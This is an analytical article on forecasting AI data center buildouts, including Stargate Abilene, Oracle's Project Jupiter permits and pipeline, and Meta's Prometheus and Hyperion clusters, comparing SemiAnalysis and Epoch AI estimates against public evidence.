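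The later deals mostly support them. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the two companies and SoftBank announced five more sites in September, three with Oracle and two with SoftBank. In each case OpenAI was working with one main partner, which was to own the chips, so the sites can be explained without a jointly owned company.

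Ellison had forecast more than $130 billion of new contracts over the following year, and SemiAnalysis wrote that this confirmed its expectations, but the July deal alone was worth more than twice that amount.

SemiAnalysis also thought SoftBank didn't have "anywhere close to the money required". That may be true of the full $500 billion, but SoftBank's subsidiary was putting a roof on its first Milam County building by March 2026.

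### When is a finished building running?

Epoch AI's history of Abilene shows how little an outsider can tell once the roof is on.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe announcement and satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State building filing and satellite images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
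| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Extrapolation from an earlier building |

The first version of Epoch AI's Stargate article, from April 17, 2026, put Abilene at 0.6 GW of gross power, with four buildings running. The third and fourth looked complete in an image from March 24, and according to a filing, the fourth was due by then. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which was enough for only two buildings. The next day Epoch cut its figure to 0.3 GW and moved the campus's expected completion from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. The corrected article still says that four of the eight buildings were operational, apparently because nobody updated that sentence.

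The estimate fell by half because of one sentence from the company that owns the chips, though the satellite image had not changed. Epoch's current entry does mention, as a clue in the March image, that fewer cars were parked beside the new buildings than beside the two in use. Parked cars are a sensible thing to check, but basing a numerical estimate on them would be risky.

Even the May date is partly a guess, because Epoch allowed the third and fourth buildings another month after Oracle's post. Cleanview reports that both were due in March according to building permits, and that they were still not online in June according to a press release from Crusoe, the developer. Cleanview is more likely to be right, because the developer's statement is better evidence than Epoch's one-month allowance. Oracle's September statement shows only that the buildings were ready by then.

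The figure for November is weaker still. Epoch reasoned that the eighth building looked about as complete in March as the third had the previous September, and that the third took seven more months. But Epoch's own timeline shows the third building running in late May, eight months after September. On that schedule, the eighth building would have started running in late November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

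Buildings can also go offline after they start operating. During its first winter, the campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

### The expansion OpenAI turned down

The September 2025 announcement included another 600 MW next to the Abilene campus, but OpenAI had declined it by early 2026. Oracle still planned to build it for a different AI customer, then dropped the plan too, The Information reported in March. The Information's reporter rejected the idea that demand for AI computing was cooling, and Epoch says OpenAI moved the capacity to other sites.

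Microsoft took the space, agreeing with Crusoe on an adjacent 900 MW site. The 600 and 900 MW figures may refer to the same plan, because at Abilene's ratio of total to IT power, 600 MW of IT power needs nearly 900 MW in total.

There is little evidence that SemiAnalysis predicted OpenAI's decision on the Abilene expansion. Knuhtsen and colleagues open their June 2026 article with a list of delays and deliveries the firm predicted correctly, and the expansion isn't on it. SemiAnalysis often lists its successes, so it would probably have included this one. The decision would have been hard to predict from outside, since OpenAI made it in private talks before there was anything to photograph.

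### Two gas plants just under the limit

OpenAI's partners chose to generate their own power to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of generation planned across the Stargate sites. It estimates that Amazon's grid-connected campus for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that. Because onsite generation needs permits, outsiders can use permit files to track much of what is uncertain about the sites.

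The best example is Project Jupiter, the campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle confirmed in January 2026 that it was the tenant (Pitcock, 2026, *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico*). Under the original public schedule, construction was to start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026.

In November 2025 a company called Acoma applied to the New Mexico Environment Department to build two gas plants, East and West. A plant that can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year counts as a major source and needs a much slower permit. Acoma asked for limits on nitrogen oxides just below that line. The regulator calculated what the equipment could actually emit, as Knuhtsen and colleagues describe:

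| Plant | Limit requested (tons a year) | Regulator's estimate of possible emissions |
|---|---|---|
| East | 248.90 | up to 521 |
| West | 249.97 | up to 388 |

The plan depended on splitting the project in two, because even the requested limits add up to 499 tons, about twice the threshold. The regulator also objected that the limits left too little margin to enforce. The developer had not settled on its equipment either, and the application for the West plant listed 34 turbines of two models "depending on availability for purchase".

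Oracle backed the plants anyway, and *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026) announced a letter of support in early March. Later that month, the state ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from April 22 to July 21, a change The Durango Herald also reported. The regulator had received about 7,155 comments.

SemiAnalysis says it warned clients of a delay in March, though that note isn't public. The permit files were public, and anyone who read the December letters could have seen that the schedule was in trouble. A satellite image would have shown only foundations going in.

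On April 27 the developer withdrew both applications and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and the new plan would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The new applicant was Yucca Growth Infrastructure. *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application* (Cimino, 2026), an objection from a community group, identifies the company as Acoma under another name.

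The switch largely solved the nitrogen oxide problem but did much less to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Under the new permit, these could still exceed those of Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). The campus also remained just as dependent on a gas pipeline.

### Eighteen miles of pipe

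Transwestern, a pipeline company, had agreed in September 2025 to supply the site by August 15, 2026. It planned a 17.77-mile pipe costing about $60 million and carrying 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough to supply about 4.9 GW of heat. At an electrical efficiency of 50%, that gas would produce 2.4 GW of electricity, almost exactly the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for the campus. Project Jupiter would therefore need the pipe's full capacity if built to its planned size.

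In January 2026 Transwestern asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast-track approval. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the project is approved automatically if nobody protests by April 13. If someone protests and doesn't withdraw the protest within 30 days, FERC has to consider the request.

FERC's own staff filed the protest on the last day. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the application lacked clearance from New Mexico's historic preservation office. The State Land Office had also refused to let the pipe cross state land. The 30 days ran out on May 13 without the clearance, and two days later FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land. Transwestern answered that there was no workable alternative.

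SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. On June 10, Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027.

### 2027 or 2029

Some of the news since June has favored Oracle. In July, FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) set a timetable for the pipeline review. The Interior Department authorized the pipeline to cross 16 miles of federal land after a 14-day environmental review, Grant County Beat reported. In September, the New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously lifted a stay on the air permit (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

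In October, state emails showed that recent modeling had doubled some estimates of pollution from the fuel cells, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Oracle responded by promising to cut the site's emissions by more than 30%. Meanwhile, the state's Justice Department was opposing FERC's environmental assessment of the pipeline. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) reported that the air permit decision, expected in November, might slip again. By October 30, neither the regulator nor the hearing officer would commit to a date, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

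Construction has gone ahead without a permit for the site's power plant or a pipeline to feed it. More than 2,700 people were working on the campus in July, according to Oracle's *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026), and by late October crews were working around the cooling equipment. An analyst using the chiller method from Colossus 2 would soon credit the site with a lot of capacity despite the missing permit and pipeline.

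Oracle's date looks very hard to meet. At the end of October, eight months remained to obtain the air permit and FERC's approval, lay the pipe and start the fuel cells. But SemiAnalysis's date isn't well supported by public evidence either. The obstacles it lists put 2027 at risk but don't explain a delay until 2029. Transwestern originally allowed six and a half months from its application to the first gas, including approval. If FERC and the state both approve the project in the first half of 2027, gas could plausibly arrive by early 2028. A delay until 2029 would probably require a refusal, a successful lawsuit or a long fight over the state land. Epoch's April forecast, made before the fast track failed, had the entire campus finished by the end of 2028, while SemiAnalysis expects it to be only starting up in 2029.

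## Satellite images and inside sources: Meta's tents, Prometheus and Hyperion

On July 11, 2025, SemiAnalysis reported in *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) that Meta had started putting AI chips in tents. The report combined satellite images with information from inside the company. The images showed very light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no diesel generators. Unnamed sources, at least some of them in Meta's infrastructure organization, supplied the clusters' internal names, Prometheus for the one in Ohio and Hyperion for the one in Louisiana.

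Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced both clusters under those names, so the sources clearly had some real information. Quartz reported that Zuckerberg also cited SemiAnalysis for the claim that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a "1GW+ supercluster". The citation is weaker support than it sounds, because Zuckerberg knew Meta's schedule better than any outsider and SemiAnalysis had got some of its information from Meta's own staff. In the free part of its report, SemiAnalysis also calls Prometheus a 1 GW cluster without ranking it first.

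Zuckerberg didn't mention the tents, but a Meta spokesperson confirmed them to Business Insider and stressed that they would hold only part of the supercluster. Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president of data centers, later wrote that the company was building "weatherproof 'tents'" for its GPU clusters in months instead of years, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026).

### What a tent gives up

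Meta's older data centers were three-story, H-shaped buildings cooled by outside air. They took about two years to build and were extremely efficient, with a PUE below 1.1, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025), a summary of an interview with Ontiveros. The tents are less efficient. They also have no backup generators, and Patel and colleagues thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days, when the grid is short of power.

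Losing power matters less for training than for a website, because engineers save a model's progress and can restart from there. Training also stops often for other reasons. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account of the cluster, reports an average of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while training the Muse Wonder models. On 100,000 chips, that is about one every half hour. A power cut would stop every chip at once and could last much longer, but Meta already needs good systems for restarting.

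The tents went up quickly, but many then had no power. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* dates land clearing for a group of tents at the northern end of the site to June 2025. One had a roof by mid-October. In an image from August 31, 2026, the northern tents looked finished, but the gas plants to power them weren't ready. Epoch expected the first six tents to start operating around November 30, about 18 months after land clearing. Data Centre Magazine gives 18 to 24 months for a conventional data center, so these tents saved little or no time overall. Another six may not start until July 2028, although Epoch calls that date conservative.

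In the July 2025 report, Patel and colleagues had already written that Meta was working with Williams, a gas pipeline company, on two 200 MW plants to supply the power, and they listed 15 turbines and 15 piston engines for one of them. Such an exact list probably came from a permit application or a supplier, since images couldn't have shown equipment that hadn't arrived. Epoch later counted the exhaust stacks as turbines were installed at the southern plant, and found seven in January 2026 and ten in March.

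The best evidence of what was running is an infrared drone video taken on August 31. Epoch estimated from it that 139 MW of the southern plant's 200 MW was operating. The roof vents of four of the six tents next to the plant were bright with heat, and the other two were dark. Two-thirds of the tents and about two-thirds of the plant were therefore running, so the two separate signs of activity match well.

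Epoch AI had overestimated Prometheus's computing power because it relied on ordinary satellite images. Epoch measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the computing power of a site's mix of AI chips. Its June 2026 ranking listed Prometheus at 680,000 H100-equivalents on May 18, but its October entry lists 419,000 for the same day. The June ranking also showed Prometheus becoming the world's largest AI data center by computing power twice that year, but the revised figures never put it first.

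### One cluster on six campuses

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis published a follow-up, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), which describes Prometheus as 27 data centers on six campuses. Five of the campuses are within 6 km of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. Epoch also lists 27 buildings but places them all in New Albany, so the two lists probably aren't the same.

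Distance slows synchronous training, in which thousands of chips each process part of the data, share their results, and wait for each other before the next step. Inside one of Meta's network regions, a message takes 1 to 10 microseconds. Over 100 km it takes at least 500, because light can't travel through fiber any faster. Kan and colleagues conclude that Meta has to train asynchronously across campuses, so that chips don't have to wait for distant ones. They expect pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, to stay within one region. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks, is much easier to spread across regions.

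Lee and colleagues, however, write that Prometheus will eventually have about 1 million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". The distance between the six campuses doesn't rule this out. A training step on a large model can last several seconds, so the chips could wait half a millisecond for distant results once per step. That delay would be too long for the messages they exchange many times within a step, for instance when several chips share the work of a single layer, so distance limits which parts of the work Meta can split between campuses.

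Kan and colleagues also write that Prometheus has grown from about 1 GW to more than 3 GW within two years. Most of this must be planned capacity, because they say Meta has slightly less than 1 GW under construction there and only part of the cluster is running. The building-by-building figures that would explain the increase are behind the paywall.

Epoch's projection for Prometheus ends at 1,022 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2028. Even with a high PUE of 1.4, that is only 1.4 GW of gross power, so the difference between IT and gross power explains little of the gap. The sixth campus could explain some of it, as could buildings that Meta hasn't started, which Epoch generally leaves out. Meta has room to expand, with 801 acres of undeveloped land in central Ohio, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*.

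Meta's target of 1 million GPUs would require about 1.8 GW of IT power, based on the 1.8 kW per GB200 implied by SemiAnalysis's Colossus 2 estimate. The total would be higher if many of the GPUs are newer chips that draw more power. Epoch's figure is therefore probably too low for the finished cluster. SemiAnalysis's 3 GW is plausible, but Meta hasn't confirmed it.

### Hyperion's buildings are ahead of its power

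SemiAnalysis's forecast for Hyperion is easier to test because Hyperion is a single campus. In July 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that its first phase would have more than 1.5 GW of IT power and that it would be the world's largest campus by the end of 2027. A year later Kan and colleagues counted 1.5 GW under construction, in three buildings of 400 MW and three of 100 MW. They describe the 400 MW buildings as the largest in the world.

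The construction side of the forecast looks good. An image from September 19, 2026, showed three complete buildings with nearly all their cooling equipment in place, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. Several more were well advanced, and the outline of a ninth was visible.

None of them was running, though, and Epoch doesn't expect any IT power until the end of 2028, when Entergy, the local utility, expects to finish two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW. Epoch forecasts 1,117 MW of IT power then and 2,064 MW a year later, once a third plant opens. In June, Epoch still expected Hyperion to start in January 2028. If the new schedule is right, SemiAnalysis's forecast will be entirely wrong, because the campus will have no computers running at the end of 2027.

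Epoch may be too pessimistic about the start date. Entergy could use the rest of its grid to supply some buildings before the new plants are ready. Epoch's estimate seems to rely on the grid too. It adds 947 MW of computers when the third plant opens, but the first two plants average only 754 MW each. If the third is about the same size, the rest of the electricity has to come from somewhere else. Meta has little reason to leave finished buildings empty for two years if Entergy can power even one of them.

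Hyperion might not be the largest campus even if it reaches a full 1.5 GW by the end of 2027, because Epoch expects Colossus 2 to have slightly more than that in early 2027.

Meta's long-term target is much larger. When Zuckerberg announced Hyperion, the plan was to reach up to 5 GW "over several years". In February 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Meta had quietly bought about 1,400 acres next to its original 2,250. Meta formally expanded the project on July 13, raising its commitment from $10 billion to more than $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). The state's announcement, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* (Louisiana Economic Development), specifies 5 GW of IT capacity but gives no completion date.

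The $50 billion can't cover the chips as well. Epoch estimates that 2,064 MW costs $78.2 billion with chips included. At that rate, 5 GW would cost about $190 billion.

Most of the expansion also depends on power plants that don't have approval yet. Entergy wants to build seven more gas plants for Meta, for a total of ten. One of the original three is already over budget (Hawkins (2026), *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven*). Louisiana's Public Service Commission plans to vote on the new plants on December 16. As of December 2, local groups were asking a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted its fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins (2026), *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*).

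In August, the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted 3–1 against making information about jobs and power demand at Meta's project available through subpoenas, which an independent judge had recommended (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key*). Analysts can still count power plants and chillers, but they can't compare those counts with the demand Meta expects.

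Kan and colleagues describe five gigawatt-scale Meta projects: Prometheus, Hyperion, and sites in El Paso, Indiana and Iowa. Satellite images show that the Iowa site was empty in May 2025 and had a full gigawatt under construction in May 2026. SemiAnalysis says it told subscribers in June 2025 that Meta had leased the site, but that note isn't public. The images can't confirm the tenant, and Meta's name doesn't appear on a building it rents. Meta has since announced another 1 GW campus near Edmonton, Canada, which it expects to take two to three years (Collins, 2026, *Meta announces its first data center in Canada*).

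### Who reached a gigawatt first?

SemiAnalysis has backed two different companies as the first to reach a gigawatt. In July 2025, Zuckerberg cited it as saying that Meta was on track to be the first lab with a gigawatt cluster. By September, it was calling xAI's Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in the title of a report by Ontiveros and colleagues. The claims don't strictly contradict each other, because one was about a lab's cluster and the other about a data center. But neither company appears to have been first, since Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to Cleanview.

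Epoch's estimates give a different answer depending on the measure:

| Milestone at one campus | First to reach it | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of gross power | New Carlisle | March 2026 |
| 1 GW of IT power | New Carlisle | October 2026 |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | Colossus 2 | June 2026 |

The March date depends on an assumption about cooling. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 910 MW of IT power that month, which exceeds 1 GW of gross power only if the PUE is at least 1.10. Epoch's default for Amazon is 1.2, so the claim is probably right. It isn't certain, because the campus cools its computers directly with outside air, and Meta's air-cooled buildings had PUEs below 1.1.

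The October date is even less certain. Epoch AI estimated the last two buildings' opening dates from when their roofs were finished, adding four months for unfinished equipment. Those buildings took the campus to 1,037 MW. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on November 6. Later that month, Epoch raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which made it the largest. Given Epoch's wide margin of error, Colossus 2 could easily have passed 1 GW of IT power before New Carlisle did.

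xAI does better on chips because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2, which provides less computing power for each megawatt. In Epoch's late November ranking, New Carlisle has 26% more IT power than Abilene but about 20% less computing power. For a company that wants to train a model, computing power is the more useful measure.

Prometheus hasn't reached 1 GW in any of Epoch's estimates. In the July 2025 interview, Ontiveros predicted 1 GW at the servers by the end of 2026. The late November ranking lists Prometheus at 676 MW, exactly what Epoch had forecast in October for November 30, so the figure may not reflect any new observation of the site. For SemiAnalysis to be right, the distant sixth campus and anything else Epoch has missed would have to supply another 324 MW by the end of December, equivalent to about 13 tents at Epoch's average of roughly 26 MW each. In its October account,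 Meta called Prometheus "gigawatt-scale" and its first phase complete, but gave no figure in megawatts.

Counting whole campuses is also a problem because Zuckerberg was talking about a cluster, meaning chips networked to work together. Epoch's campus totals include buildings that may not be networked at all. Nobody has shown publicly that any company has used a full gigawatt for a single training job.

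### Frontier models or advertising?

Knowing a data center's power in megawatts isn't enough to determine what Meta uses its chips for. The company trains frontier models at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group Zuckerberg set up in 2025, but it also needs a lot of computing power to choose which posts and advertisements people see. GPUs give off heat during both kinds of work, so analysts can't distinguish the two even with infrared video.

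Lee and colleagues say the first phase of Prometheus trained the Muse models. On an earnings call in early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending supported its core business. Ontiveros estimated that year's capital spending at about $70 billion, including roughly $30 billion for Llama infrastructure.

For more detail, SemiAnalysis relies on its own modeling. It estimates how Meta divides its capacity each quarter among the Superintelligence Labs, other AI and everything else, according to *Meta Compute* (Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026). The article says most new capacity goes to the Labs, but only subscribers can see the figures, and the public text doesn't explain how the firm estimates the split.

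The split affects comparisons between AI companies a lot. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, but they acknowledge that recommendations and advertising will use a "meaningful portion" of it. For a more cautious estimate, they count only certain well-known sites as belonging to the Labs, which makes Meta's training capacity comparable to that of its two rivals. This is a sensible way to avoid overstating Meta's position, but SemiAnalysis still has to know what each site is for.

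In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its count for Prometheus, removing five data centers and the first tent after hearing from an industry expert familiar with the project, according to its *Changelog*. The expert said the tent wasn't for AI. The correction cut the cluster's projected computing power from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. The tent in SemiAnalysis's July 2025 images may well have been the same one. Meta has since confirmed that it puts GPUs in tents, so SemiAnalysis's report was right about the strategy even if that tent held no AI chips.

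Meta may soon have a third use for its capacity, as Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to rent some out on the same 90-day notice as SpaceX. They estimate that 200 MW could bring in $10 billion a year. If Meta does this, a building could switch from training Muse to serving an outside customer and back within a year, and satellite images would not show the change.
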